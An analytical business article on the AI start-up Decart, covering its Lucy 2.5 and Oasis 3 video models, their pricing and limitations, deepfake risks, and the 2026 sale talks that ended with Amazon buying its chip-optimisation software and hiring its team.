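Keeping chip details secret was probably the hardest problem. To tune software for a new chip, engineers need to know its strengths and weaknesses, sometimes before it goes on sale. Amazon would not want those details to reach Nvidia, and Nvidia would be just as careful about its own plans. Companies usually protect such information with confidentiality agreements and by limiting what shareholders can see. Nvidia apparently had no board seat, which would have helped.

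Decart's backers could also have put off customers that compete with them. A retailer, for instance, might hesitate to share its sales plans with a supplier partly owned by eBay. But Amazon, a large customer, expanded its work with Decart even though it competes with eBay in online shopping and with Nvidia in chips.

Andrej Karpathy, another individual backer, now works at Anthropic, according to InvestGame. This may have given him a conflict of interest when Anthropic later discussed buying Decart, though there is no sign that he took part in the talks.

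Sales to shareholders are also weaker evidence of demand than sales to outsiders, because an investor might buy a product partly to help the company it has backed. But the financial incentive is small. Suppose eBay owned 0.25% of Decart and spent an extra $2 million on its models. If the market valued Decart at 80 times its revenue, the extra sales would add $160 million to its value, and eBay's share would be $400,000. eBay would still need a good use for the models to justify the other $1.6 million.

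## Summer 2026: the models released after the round

When it announced the round in May, Decart promised new versions of Lucy and Oasis "in the coming weeks". Oasis 3 came out around 10 June and Lucy 2.5 in July, roughly on schedule, but the new models did not confirm every claim in the announcement.

| What Decart said in May | What it released |
|---|---|
| Lucy responds in under 30 milliseconds | Lucy 2.5 with "near-zero latency" and no figure |
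| Full-HD video at up to 100 frames per second | Lucy 2.5 at 30 frames per second, and Oasis 3 at 22 in a lower resolution |
| Oasis generates "physically accurate" simulations | Oasis 3, with no measurements of physical accuracy |

Decart still advertises 100 frames per second on its Lucy product page, but the page is carelessly written. Decart has pasted the latency and frame rate of Oasis 3 under the question "How can I use Lucy?"

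### What changed in Lucy 2.5

Lucy 2.5 edits live or recorded video according to a written instruction. *Real-Time Video Editing with AI* (Ozuysal, 2026) describes a shopping host whose tan handbag turns green during a broadcast after a colleague types a line of text. Virtual fittings and character changes also require a reference picture of at least 512 × 512 pixels. Decart adds detail to short instructions before applying them unless the user turns this feature off, as a brand that needs an exact colour probably would.

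Lucy 2.5 runs in full HD at 30 frames per second, like Lucy 2. Decart added object removal and effects such as fire, water and slime. It also advertises better results with small objects and objects away from the centre of the picture.

To learn an edit, a model needs pairs of videos that differ only in that edit, such as a street with and without a parked car. Few such pairs exist, so Decart started with edited still images, which are easier to make, and trained other models to apply each edit throughout a video. This method can produce as many examples as Decart can pay for, but Lucy may also learn the mistakes of the models that made them.

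Lucy 2.5 keeps an edit stable with a new method that Decart calls "self-anchoring". Soon after the stream starts, the model takes a snapshot of its own output and uses that as its reference. If a shop's reference picture shows a coat under studio lights and the shopper is in a dim bedroom, the coat on screen should look darker than in the picture, so the picture is a poor guide for the next frame. The snapshot already shows the coat on the shopper in the bedroom light. A mistake in the snapshot, such as a missing button, would probably persist.

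Decart says streams now stay stable over "dramatically longer horizons". It had claimed in January that Lucy 2 could run indefinitely, so the earlier model was presumably less stable than that claim suggested.

Decart published no test scores for Lucy 2.5. The fourfold speedup it advertised comes from storing numbers in fewer bits, and the company reported no separate gain from the model's fused kernels. The frame rate stayed at 30 frames per second, so Decart probably used any time saved to shorten the delay, run a larger model or lower the running cost.

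A competitor has published more. *JoyAI-Video-Edit*, a paper from August 2026 with code from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, presents a live editor that did substantially better than existing ones in automatic tests and human ratings. It edits 720p video at about 30 frames per second on a single Nvidia B200 GPU.

### The price of live editing

Decart also sells Lucy 2.5 through fal, which provides access to many developers' models, for four cents per second, or $144 an hour. Decart advertises real-time video at one cent per second, but that price probably refers to Lucy Restyle 2, which only changes the style of the picture. Decart's *Pricing* lists Lucy Restyle 2 at one cent, and Lucy 2.1, the previous editing model, at two cents for 720p video.

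At four cents per second, a two-minute virtual fitting costs $4.80. If a shop earns $40 on a coat and one fitting in ten leads to an extra sale, the ten fittings cost $48 and the shop loses $8. At two cents per second, they cost $24 and the shop makes $16.

Customers may be able to pay less by buying directly from Decart. Decart's *Edit video with controlled, targeted prompts* lists a standard rate of two credits per second and a rate of four for a "fast" mode with lower latency. If a credit is worth one cent, the standard mode costs half as much as Lucy 2.5 does on fal.

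The JD.com result suggests that prices could fall a lot. If a B200 rents for $5 an hour, editing one 720p stream costs $5 an hour. Full HD has 2.25 times as many pixels, which might raise the cost to about $11, still less than a tenth of $144. But Decart also has to pay for staff and idle chips, and Lucy may be a larger model.

### How a driving program practises in Oasis 3

Oasis 3 generates the view that follows from a driving program's actions, which engineers call closed-loop simulation. A driving program can also learn from recorded video, but if it steers left where the human driver steered right, the video still follows the human driver's path and doesn't show where steering left would have led.

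Decart's *Oasis 3 Preview Realtime*, a guide for developers, describes how a session works:

1. The developer describes a scene in words, such as a motorway at sunset.
2. The driving program sends four pairs of numbers. The first number in each pair sets the throttle, from −1 (brake or reverse) to 1 (forward). The second sets the steering, from −1 (left) to 1 (right).
3. Oasis 3 returns four frames from each of three forward-facing cameras, at 768 × 512 pixels.
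4. The program uses these frames to choose its next four actions, and the cycle repeats.

Four frames last 0.18 seconds at 22 frames per second, and the program cannot change its actions during that time. If a child appears in the first frame, the program cannot brake until the next set of frames. The computing delay matters less because the simulation pauses until the next actions arrive.

If the developer adds a score for good driving, the program can learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers can also test a finished program in Oasis 3. Decart suggests that people could steer through the simulation too, to record examples for the program to copy.

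Test results from Oasis 3 are hard to compare because Decart's guide describes no way to place a pedestrian at a chosen spot or repeat a drive exactly, and a new description restarts the scene. If one version of a driving program crashes in three drives out of 100 and the next version in two, the second may have met easier traffic. A developer would need many more drives to tell which version is safer.

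The robotaxi company Waymo has built a similar simulator for its own use. Waymo (2026) describes a model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can simulate events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo's engineers can specify the layout of a scene, and the model also generates lidar data, the distances a car measures with lasers. Oasis 3 offers neither feature, but outside developers can use it.

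Decart trained Oasis 3 on an open Nvidia dataset and runs it on Nvidia B200 systems at the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Weights & Biases' *How Decart built Oasis 3, the first API-accessible world model*. Nvidia also invested in the May round.

### Learning from a faulty simulation

Decart's product page, *Oasis 3*, describes the model as "not a physics engine", although Robotics and Automation News (2026) credited Oasis 3 with a "uniquely powerful physics engine". The model predicts what a video of a movement would look like, whereas a physics engine calculates the movement from quantities such as mass and friction.

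The difference could matter a lot when a car brakes on snow. If the tyres can slow it by only 2 metres per second each second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 48 metres to stop. On a dry road, where the tyres can slow it by 7 metres per second each second, it needs about 14 metres. A video model trained on little footage of hard braking on snow might generate a convincing snowy road but still show the car stopping in 14 metres. A driving program trained on that video would learn to brake far too late.

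Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse because it favours whatever earns the highest score, including behaviour that works only because the simulation is wrong. In the first Oasis, a hill could vanish when the player looked away. If cars vanish from Oasis 3 in the same way, a program could learn to get rid of an obstacle by turning away from it.

The scoring can go wrong too. Oasis 3 returns only pictures and does not report collisions. In Decart's own demonstration, a second model estimates distances in the front camera's picture, and the drive ends when a collision looks likely. The program gains points for moving forward and loses them for turning. If the second model fails to detect a thin post, the program can drive through it without a penalty. Because the second model checks only the front view, it could also miss a side collision with a cyclist. Decart keeps both models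 fixed during training, so neither improves when the program exploits such an error.

To limit errors, Decart trained Oasis 3 on real-world data, designed it to keep the three camera views consistent, and gave it a way to correct drift during long drives. These steps should make the video more stable and realistic, but they don't show that a simulated car stops in the right distance. To test that, Decart could start the model from a frame of a real drive, feed in the recorded throttle and steering, and compare where the simulated and real cars end up. It has not published such a test, or any evidence that a program trained in Oasis drives better on a real road.

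Nvidia researchers have found a way around part of the problem. In *Lyra 2.0*, Shen, Bahmani and colleagues (2026) generate a video of a walk through a scene and store the geometry of each frame, which helps the model redraw places it has already shown. They also train the model to correct its own drift. They can then convert the video into a 3D scene and load it into Isaac Sim, a simulator whose physics engine calculates how a robot moves and what it hits. A wall may still have the wrong shape, but the robot cannot pass through it just because a video model failed to draw the collision. The converted scene does not by itself supply the moving traffic that a driving program also needs.

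The Next Web's *Decart’s Lucy 2.5 unlocks new live video effects* suggests combining Lucy's effects with Oasis 3, for example to test a self-driving car in dense fog. This should work best for effects that change only what the car sees. Fog only hides the road, but ice also changes how the tyres grip it. The same limit applies to Decart's earlier proposal to use Lucy 2 to turn one recording of a robot into thousands. An edit can safely change the colour of a cup, but if it makes the cup two centimetres wider, the recorded movement of the robot's hand no longer fits.

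Decart's legal terms also fit poorly with its plans for Oasis. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on 1 June, prohibits any use of its products "where failure could cause death, severe injury" or significant damage. Read literally, this could rule out using Oasis 3 to train software for real cars, the first market Decart designed it for. Decart probably did not intend this, but the wording had become stricter just before the launch. The policy that Decart (2025) published in November allowed exceptions by agreement.

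### Who uses the models

Decart says that some of the world's leading enterprises use Lucy, but it has named few of them. Dmytro Kornilov, the founder of LOOOK.AI, says on the product page that Decart's software lets AI blend into shops and improve their business, but he gives no sales figures. Amazon and eBay are also Decart customers, though Decart has not disclosed how much either uses Lucy.

By late November, Decart had released Lucy 2.6 and version 3.6 of a separate model for virtual fittings. These releases are indirect evidence of demand, since a company of Decart's size would be unlikely to keep updating a model for clothes shops if it saw no market there.

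There is less evidence for Oasis 3, which Decart still labelled a preview. Decart says it works closely with "industry leaders" in robotics but does not name them. The only company logos on its Oasis page are those of two suppliers, Nvidia and CoreWeave. Huxiu's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, noted on 30 November that Decart had not disclosed how many customers paid for Oasis or how much they spent.

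Price may determine how quickly this market grows. Decart expects customers to simulate millions of hours, and even at one cent per second, a million hours would cost $36 million.

### Live impersonation

The feature that turns a streamer into a cartoon character could also make a caller look like someone else. The caller would need a picture of that person, a webcam and an instruction to swap the character. Lucy edits video but not sound, so an impersonator would need another tool for the voice. A ten-minute session on fal costs $24, which is little for someone trying to trick a company into making a large payment.

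A researcher whose laboratory develops deepfake detection tools predicted in Fortune (2025) that scammers would switch from fixed videos to avatars that respond during a call. The researcher expected that looking closely at the picture would no longer be enough to spot a fake, and that viewers would have to rely on detection software and on cryptographic signatures that show where a video came from.

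Decart's policy forbids users to impersonate a real person without clear disclosure and "verifiable consent". Decart can suspend users who break the rules and report them to the authorities. It leaves much of the work of preventing abuse to developers who build products with Lucy. They must moderate content, give people a way to report abuse, and have staff review difficult cases.

Decart is often in a better position to do this than the developers. During a session on fal, the video travels directly between the user's browser and Decart, Ozuysal explains. Decart processes every frame, but a developer would have to add its own checks to see the altered video. Decart has not said whether it screens those frames or asks for proof of consent before a character swap. In its 2025 policy, it mentioned "safety technologies" and acknowledged that users might still generate illegal content. The 2026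 version drops that passage and keeps a general reference to "robust safeguards".

The policy also forbids users to remove watermarks or metadata that mark the output as AI-generated, but it does not guarantee that Lucy adds any. Metadata would give little protection on a live call, because the calling program normally discards it when re-encoding the video. A watermark in the picture might survive, but it would help the victim only if the calling program checked for it.

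No publicly known fraud case appears to involve Lucy. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because victims rarely learn which software altered the face they saw.

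## August to November 2026: failed sale talks and Amazon's purchase

Less than three months after announcing the round, Decart was in talks to sell itself. Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon each looked like the probable buyer at some point, and the reported price ranged from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. The companies disclosed almost nothing until Amazon announced its agreement, so accounts of the talks come mainly from unnamed people, some of whom had an interest in how the talks were reported.

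| Date in 2026 | News |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Decart is discussing a sale, and Nvidia is a possible buyer |
| 13 August | Anthropic is in talks to buy Decart for about $6 billion |
| 14 August | Amazon, SpaceX and Nebius have also shown interest |
| 7 September | Anthropic has withdrawn |
| 11 October | Amazon is in talks at up to $7 billion |
| 23 November | Amazon announces an agreement |

### Nvidia's offer and the other bidders

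Calcalist broke the news on 10 August. According to NEWSru.co.il's *"Калькалист": израильский стартап Decart отказал NVIDIA ради "более крупного инвестора"* (2026), Calcalist reported that Decart had turned Nvidia down for a "larger investor" and expected a price of $6 billion to $7 billion. Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026), published the same morning, gave a lower price and still listed Nvidia among the possible buyers. Anthropic, which soon emerged as the preferred buyer, was a much smaller business than Nvidia, so either the "larger investor" was someone else or the description was wrong.

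Accounts differ on who ended the talks with Nvidia. Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) says Nvidia "exited" them, which suggests that Nvidia lost interest. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) says Leitersdorf and Shalev rejected Nvidia's offer even though it was higher than Anthropic's. They and Decart's other shareholders preferred Anthropic shares because they expected Anthropic to go public soon.

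i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) also says that the founders favoured Anthropic. It adds that Decart tried to revive the talks with Nvidia after Anthropic withdrew, and that Nvidia declined. The likeliest sequence is therefore that Decart rejected Nvidia in August and Nvidia rejected Decart in September. Simply Wall St was summarising other reports for share investors, so its choice of verb is weak evidence to the contrary.

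Taking a lower offer in shares can make sense. Suppose Nvidia had offered $6.5 billion in cash and Anthropic $6 billion in shares. Decart's owners would have done better with Anthropic if its share price rose by more than 8.3% before they could sell. They would also have risked a fall in the price or a late listing.

The reports also mention several other companies in less detail. Simply Wall St names Amazon, the cloud company Nebius, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ynet listed Google as well in mid-August. In November, Shahaf and Lior (2026), in *"וואו" של מאסק ו-7.5 מיליארד מאמזון*, wrote that some of the interested companies had named a price and, citing various reports, listed Nvidia, Google, SpaceX, Amazon and Nebius as bidders. Reports of interest from SpaceX, Google and Nebius deserve some caution, because a company for sale benefits when buyers believe they have competition.

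### Anthropic's offer and withdrawal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, could have used DOS to lower the cost of training its models and to serve growing demand with a limited supply of chips, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart*. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion* reports that the purchase would have been Anthropic's largest.

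Bloomberg put the price at $6 billion. Four days later, Ynet reported that Anthropic was ready to pay $7 billion, and The Jewish Press' *Israeli AI Startup Decart Nears $7 Billion Sale to Anthropic* (2026) gave roughly the same figure on 24 August. The offer may have increased during the talks, or people may have valued the same package of shares differently, since Anthropic's shares did not yet have a stock-market price.

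The companies signed a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms of a deal before the binding contract. Anthropic then carried out due diligence, in which a buyer examines the other company's technology, contracts and finances. On 7 September, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had decided not to go ahead. Anthropic could leave without paying compensation because the companies had not signed a final contract, according to Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026). Both companies declined to comment. Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic might still invest in Decart or become its customer.

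Globes gives three explanations for the withdrawal:

- **Due diligence.** Anthropic may have been less impressed by DOS after examining it, or concluded that it could build something similar or buy it elsewhere for less. It may also have found Decart's business too small. Globes attributes these suggestions to Bloomberg, which presented them as possibilities.
- **Relocation.** People close to Decart told Globes that Anthropic liked the technology but wanted to move the centre of the company's work, including most of its roughly 100 employees in Israel, to San Francisco. The founders refused to leave Tel Aviv.
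- **The share listing.** Anthropic was preparing to list at a hoped-for value of $2 trillion, and may not have wanted to make a big purchase just before. Globes describes this as market speculation.

The relocation account comes from people with a clear reason to prefer it, because Decart would have been harder to sell if other buyers had believed that Anthropic found a weakness in DOS. The account also conflicts with the Jerusalem Post's report that many in Israel expected the purchase to give Anthropic its first development centre in the country. Anthropic could have planned a small office in Tel Aviv while moving most of the engineers, but nobody has published the terms.

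Amazon's later purchase is some evidence that the technology had no serious fault. Amazon had worked with Decart since 2025 and knew its engineers' work well, and it agreed to pay more than Anthropic's reported offer. But Amazon designs its own chips and sells computing to thousands of companies, so DOS may have been worth more to Amazon than to Anthropic. All three explanations could be partly true. A buyer with mild doubts about the technology has less reason to compromise on relocation, especially while preparing a share listing.

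Decart was then in a weak position. It had refused Nvidia, which had just bought the AI company Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Globes considered Nvidia unlikely to make another purchase of the size Decart wanted. Potential buyers also knew that Anthropic had examined Decart closely and withdrawn. Globes wrote on 9 September that the founders' gamble had failed at the last minute and that Decart might struggle to find a new buyer.

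### Amazon returns

Amazon had shown interest in August, but serious negotiations probably began in late September, since Globes says they lasted two months. The talks became public on 11 October. Slashdot's *Amazon In Talks To Buy AI Startup Decart For Around $7 Billion* (2026) points out that software for moving models between chips could be particularly useful to AWS. One i24NEWS headline gave a price of only $5.5 billion.

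Nafea Bshara, the Annapurna Labs executive who had praised Decart's work in May, led the purchase for Amazon. Bshara is Israeli, and Annapurna began as an Israeli start-up. These ties may have made it easier to agree on where the team would work, if relocation was what stopped the sale to Anthropic.

Decart and Amazon signed the agreement on the night of 22 November, according to Calcalist, and Amazon announced it the next day. Amazon agreed to buy the technology behind DOS and to hire Dean Leitersdorf, Moshe Shalev and Orian Leitersdorf along with their researchers and engineers. Amazon said the technology would help it get more out of its own chips and let its cloud customers train and run models faster and more cheaply. Globes reports that Amazon will use the technology on Inferentia, an older chip designed only for inference, as well as on Trainium.

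Amazon did not mention the video models among the things it was buying. Dina attributes the statement that Amazon is not buying them to the same unnamed person who gave Bloomberg the price. The two accounts agree, so the exclusion is probably correct, but Amazon has not confirmed it directly.

### The price and how Amazon will pay it

Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026) notes that neither side disclosed the price. The $7.5 billion figure is still better supported than most numbers in this story. Calcalist published it before Amazon's announcement, which suggests that Calcalist had its own source and was not repeating Bloomberg. Globes puts the price at more than $7.5 billion.

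The form of payment is less certain. Globes reports that Amazon will pay in shares, and only if Decart's team meets targets over five years. The founders have also committed to staying at Amazon for those five years and will receive most of their money in the later years. Calcalist reports a mix of cash and shares, paid in several instalments, and does not mention targets.

The Globes article is inconsistent about the form of payment. Its tax estimate assumes that Amazon pays entirely in cash, but Globes then says the founders might choose to take part of the price in Amazon shares.

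Both newspapers could be right if Amazon is paying investors and founders differently. Buyers often give investors cash, because investors have no further part in the work, and pay founders in shares that they receive only if they stay. Calcalist would then be describing the whole payment and Globes mainly the founders' part. This is a guess based on common practice, and the contract may be different.

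Globes expects the three founders to share $4.8 billion, which would give each $1.6 billion in an equal split. If Amazon paid 10% of a founder's share after each of the first two years, 20% after the third, and 30% after each of the last two, a founder who left after two years would receive $320 million and give up nearly $1.3 billion. Globes calls a five-year commitment exceptionally long for a deal of this kind, because buyers usually assume that founders will leave as soon as their commitment ends.

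Payment in shares adds another uncertainty. If Amazon promised a fixed number of shares, a 20% fall in its share price would reduce the founders' $4.8 billion to $3.84 billion, and a 20% rise would increase it to $5.76 billion. If it promised shares worth a fixed amount, the number of shares would change instead. The targets are also unknown. They could be easy to meet, such as moving DOS to Amazon's systems on time, or they could depend on how many customers adopt Trainium.

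On the evening of the announcement, Globes compared the deal with Anthropic's offer. Anthropic's shares could have become easy to sell once the company went public, whereas Amazon's payments depend on the founders staying for a long time. But at the reported prices, the founders' 64% would have been worth $3.84 billion in a $6 billion sale to Anthropic, almost $1 billion less than Amazon's headline figure. Whether they gained from the change of buyer depends on what Anthropic's shares turn out to be worth and how many of Amazon's conditions they meet.

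### Buying the technology without the company

A buyer that acquires a whole company takes over everything, including its contracts, debts and lawsuits. In an asset purchase, the company sells the items on an agreed list and keeps the rest.

An asset purchase lets Amazon take DOS without paying for video models it doesn't want. It also lets Amazon avoid most of Decart's legal risks, including any future claims over the material Decart used to train its models or over what customers do with live impersonation.

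It also creates extra work. Employees have to agree to new contracts because buying the software does not transfer their employment. Depending on the terms, Amazon may need consent from companies that license DOS to take over their contracts with Decart. The remaining company will probably need Amazon's permission to keep using DOS, because Lucy and Oasis run on it.

Amazon had used a looser arrangement twice before. In 2024 it licensed the technology of Adept, which built AI agents, and hired its chief executive and four other co-founders. Adept continued as an independent company, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* calls the Adept deal a "not-quite acquisition". Later that year Amazon hired the three founders of the robotics company Covariant. The Decoder's *Amazon acqui hires Covariant for foundational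 robotics models and key AI talent* reports that about a quarter of the staff went with them, and that Amazon took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models. Covariant could therefore keep using its models and serving its customers.

The agreement with Decart is much closer to an ordinary acquisition. Amazon is buying the technology outright instead of licensing it, and is hiring the research and engineering team rather than a quarter of it. Decart gives up its main source of known revenue and the people who built its products. Many news reports say that Amazon is buying Decart, which is legally incorrect, but Amazon is getting most of what made the company valuable.

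### What regulators can review

Completion depends on the usual closing conditions, including regulatory approval, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced by early December that the deal had closed, which is unsurprising because companies must notify the US competition authorities before most purchases of this size and then normally wait 30 days. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, which often takes months to provide.

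Competition regulators can still review the deal even though it is a purchase of assets. American competition law covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and Israeli law treats the purchase of a company's main assets as a merger. Deals in which a buyer only hires people and takes a non-exclusive licence are harder to classify, but Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that it could review Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff and licensing of its technology. It then cleared the deal.

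Amazon's purchase could harm competition by removing a supplier that tuned models for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Amazon has little reason to keep improving software for its rivals' chips, and it has described benefits only for its own chips and customers. A company that uses DOS to run models on Google's TPUs could lose support or end up depending on a competitor of Google.

But Amazon can reasonably argue that better software for Trainium would make the market for AI chips more competitive, since Nvidia dominates that market partly because of its software. Customers could also turn to Modular, Gimlet Labs or the free tools. A regulator might ask Amazon to honour existing DOS contracts for a few years, but seems unlikely to try to block the purchase.

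### What is left of Decart

The remaining company should keep Lucy and Oasis, their customers, and its unspent cash. Decart raised $300 million six months before the sale and had spent little of its earlier funding, so it may still have a few hundred million dollars. Neither Amazon nor Decart has said who will run the models after the deal closes.

The company would find it hard to continue as before. It had about 100 employees, and Amazon is hiring the researchers and engineers. Customers of a live video service need someone to fix faults within minutes, and a model that stops improving would soon fall behind rivals such as JD.com's live editor. It is also unclear whether managers other than the founders will move to Amazon. One of them is Yossi Sariel, a former commander of Unit 8200, who joined Decart's management this year, according to Shahaf and Lior.

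Selling the models to another company would probably make more sense. A maker of editing software could use Lucy, and a robotics or car company could use Oasis. But a buyer would want at least a few engineers who understand the models, and would need either a licence to DOS or time to adapt the models to other software. Decart could also license the models to Amazon, which already sells them to its cloud customers, or shut them down and return the cash to shareholders.

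Any of these outcomes would disappoint investors who backed Decart for its models. When Toyota Ventures invested in May, it described Oasis as an engine for real-time simulation. If the sale of DOS closes on the reported terms, Toyota Ventures should make a profit, but it will own part of a company that still has Oasis without the people who built it.

### What the founders and staff stand to receive

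Globes valued the founders' 64% of the shares at $4.8 billion, based on a total of $7.5 billion for the company. Employees hold about another 6%, worth $450 million. Gilead (2026), in *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים*, gives the same total for about 100 employees, an average of $4.5 million each. Individual amounts will vary widely, because a start-up's early employees usually receive far more shares than recent ones.

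These totals match the shareholdings exactly, so they were probably calculated from them rather than taken from the contract. They assume that shareholders divide all $7.5 billion in proportion to their shares. That may not hold for money the founders receive only if they stay at Amazon, because such payments can be partly salary. If Amazon set aside $1 billion of the price as pay for the team, for example, shareholders would divide only $6.5 billion. The founders would receive $4.16 billion for their 64%, plus part of the $1 billion.

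Globes estimates that the founders could owe up to 35% of their gains in tax, or about NIS 5.5 billion. On $4.8 billion, that is about $1.7 billion, which would leave them $3.1 billion. Shahaf and Lior expect the Israeli state to collect about NIS 6 billion from the sale but stress that the total depends on many unknowns. For instance, if the founders receive Amazon shares, Globes says they will owe the tax only when they sell the shares.

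### What the investors stand to receive

The outside investors' stake of about 30% would be worth $2.25 billion at Amazon's price, about five times the $453 million they invested in the four announced rounds.

The 7.0% to 7.5% of the company that investors bought in May would be worth $525 million to $563 million, or 1.75 to 1.9 times the $300 million they paid. If Nvidia supplied $100 million of that, its shares would be worth $175 million to $188 million, and it would make a profit of at least $75 million from the sale of Decart's software to Amazon, a competitor in chips. A sale to Anthropic at $6 billion would have given the May investors 1.4 to 1.5 times their money.

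This calculation assumes that every share receives the same amount, that Amazon pays the full $7.5 billion, and that the remaining company is worth nothing. It also excludes tax and fees.

Earlier investors would do much better. The next table uses the same assumptions, treats every valuation as post-money, and accounts for the shares Decart issued in later rounds.

| Round | Invested | Value at Amazon's price | Multiple |
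|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2024 | $21 million | $1.3 billion | 63 |
| Series A, December 2024 | $32 million | $430 million | 13 |
| Series B, August 2025 | $100 million | $224 million | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | $300 million | $563 million | 1.9 |

The values add up to just over $2.5 billion, about an eighth more than the $2.25 billion that Globes' percentages imply. Shares that Decart issued to employees probably explain most of the difference, so some of these multiples are a little too high, but their order is not in doubt. The seed investors put in 5% of the money and would receive about half of the investors' proceeds, because they bought when Decart was worth $100 million.

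The outcome for the May investors depends most on how Amazon's money is divided between the company and retention pay for the team. Neither Amazon nor Decart has disclosed the split.

| Part of the price paid to Decart | Amount | Value of the May stake | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $7.5 billion | $525 million to $563 million | 1.75 to 1.9 |
| Three-quarters | $5.6 billion | $394 million to $422 million | 1.3 to 1.4 |
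| Half | $3.75 billion | $263 million to $281 million | 0.9 |

The May investors break even if Decart receives and distributes $4 billion to $4.3 billion, a little over half of the price. Below that, an ordinary liquidation preference would protect them. In the last row, they would claim their original $300 million instead of the smaller amount if their contract treats a sale of the main assets like a sale of the company, as such contracts usually do. The founders control most of the votes and would gain from a larger share for the team, so the investors had good reason to check this division carefully.

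The May investors' annual return also depends on when they are paid. If they receive 1.9 times their money when the deal closes, they will have made a very large profit in less than a year. If they have to wait five years for all of it, the same multiple works out at about 13% a year, which is modest for the risk of backing a start-up.

An asset sale can also be taxed twice. Decart may owe tax on its profit from selling DOS before it distributes anything, and shareholders then owe tax on what they receive. If Decart's tax came to 20% of the price, the May investors' multiple would fall to between 1.4 and 1.5.

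The cash and models left in Decart would add a little to the May investors' return. If the company still has $350 million and eventually pays it out, those investors would receive about $25 million, less than a tenth of what they invested. Selling Lucy and Oasis for $1 billion would bring them another $70 million to $75 million, but no buyer has publicly come forward.

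## How Decart's price compares with those of similar companies

Investors in the May round bought a share of two businesses, one selling software that makes computing cheaper and the other developing models that generate or edit video. Decart never put a separate price on either. Investors may have been paying mainly for world models, which could become a large market but had shown little revenue so far, or mainly for DOS, which already had paying customers. Several other start-ups are in only one of these businesses, so comparing their prices with Decart's is a rough way to test which explanation is more likely.

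### Rounds and sales in 2026

| Company and product | Date and status | Amount | Valuation | Main backers or buyer | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs, 3D world models | early 2026, closed | $1 billion | over $1 billion | AMD, Nvidia, Autodesk, Fidelity | no figure |
| AMI Labs, world models | March, closed | $1.03 billion | over $1.03 billion | – | no figure |
| Decart, DOS and video models | May, closed | $300 million | almost $4 billion | Radical Ventures, Nvidia | "significant", no figure |
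| General Intuition, AI agents trained on game video | June, in talks | about $300 million | just over $2 billion | Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt, reportedly | no figure |
| Emulate, world models | September, in talks | up to $700 million | $3 billion or $3.7 billion pre-money | Index, Lightspeed, Creandum | no figure |
| World Labs, sale of the company | agreed in September, completed by 17 November | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | AMD | no figure |
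| Modal, rented computing for AI | October, closed | $750 million | $15.75 billion | Accel, Kleiner Perkins | over $1 billion a year |
| Decart, sale of DOS and hiring of the team | agreed in November | about $7.5 billion | – | Amazon | no figure |

The chipmaker AMD announced on 28 September that it was buying World Labs. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026), AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion, which the companies said would be entirely in shares. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported that the purchase has since closed. The price is therefore more certain than the $7.5 billion for DOS, which comes from unnamed people and is for a deal that had not closed by early December.

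AMD had already invested in World Labs' $1 billion round earlier in the year, advised by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). A company that has just received $1 billion in cash must be worth more than that afterwards, so the amounts World Labs and AMI Labs raised are minimums for their valuations, which may have been several times higher.

Prices reported during talks are weaker evidence than prices from closed deals. Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, reported General Intuition's price while the company was still negotiating. The Chinese business site Huxiu says General Intuition later announced a round of more than $100 million, but does not give the valuation.

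Reports of Emulate's rumoured price differ. According to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, the Financial Times put it at $3.7 billion before the new money and Bloomberg put it at $3 billion. The difference equals the size of the round, so both outlets may have heard the same terms, with one mistaking a post-money valuation for a pre-money one.

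### Decart as a world-model company

Decart's valuation looks ordinary compared with those of the world-model companies. Three researchers from Google DeepMind founded Emulate in August, and by mid-September investors were discussing a post-money valuation of $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion. One of the founders, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes from text much as Oasis does. If investors would pay that much for a company about a month old, they could have valued Decart at $4 billion for Lucy and Oasis, without counting DOS.

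Emulate's price, however, may have more to do with its founders than with world models. Its valuation of $3 billion before the new money works out to $1 billion per founder. Investors have paid similar sums for well-known researchers in other parts of AI. David Silver, a former DeepMind scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

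General Intuition's price also covers a collection of gameplay data that Decart doesn't have. The company grew out of Medal, a platform where players share clips of their games, and trains its AI agents on billions of those clips. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for the data, about a quarter of the valuation General Intuition was later discussing.

World Labs is the closest match in size, but its technology differs from Decart's. Its newest model, Atlas (World Labs, 2026), gives every image it receives a position in three-dimensional space, then generates new views consistent with all the earlier images. Someone who turns away from a house in Atlas and turns back should find the same house, which the first Oasis could not guarantee. Atlas can also output a scene as a 3D object for use in other software. World Labs advertises up to a minute of high-resolution video along a planned camera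 path, whereas Oasis and Lucy respond to a user as the video plays, so Atlas would be of no use to a live streamer, though a film studio would probably prefer it.

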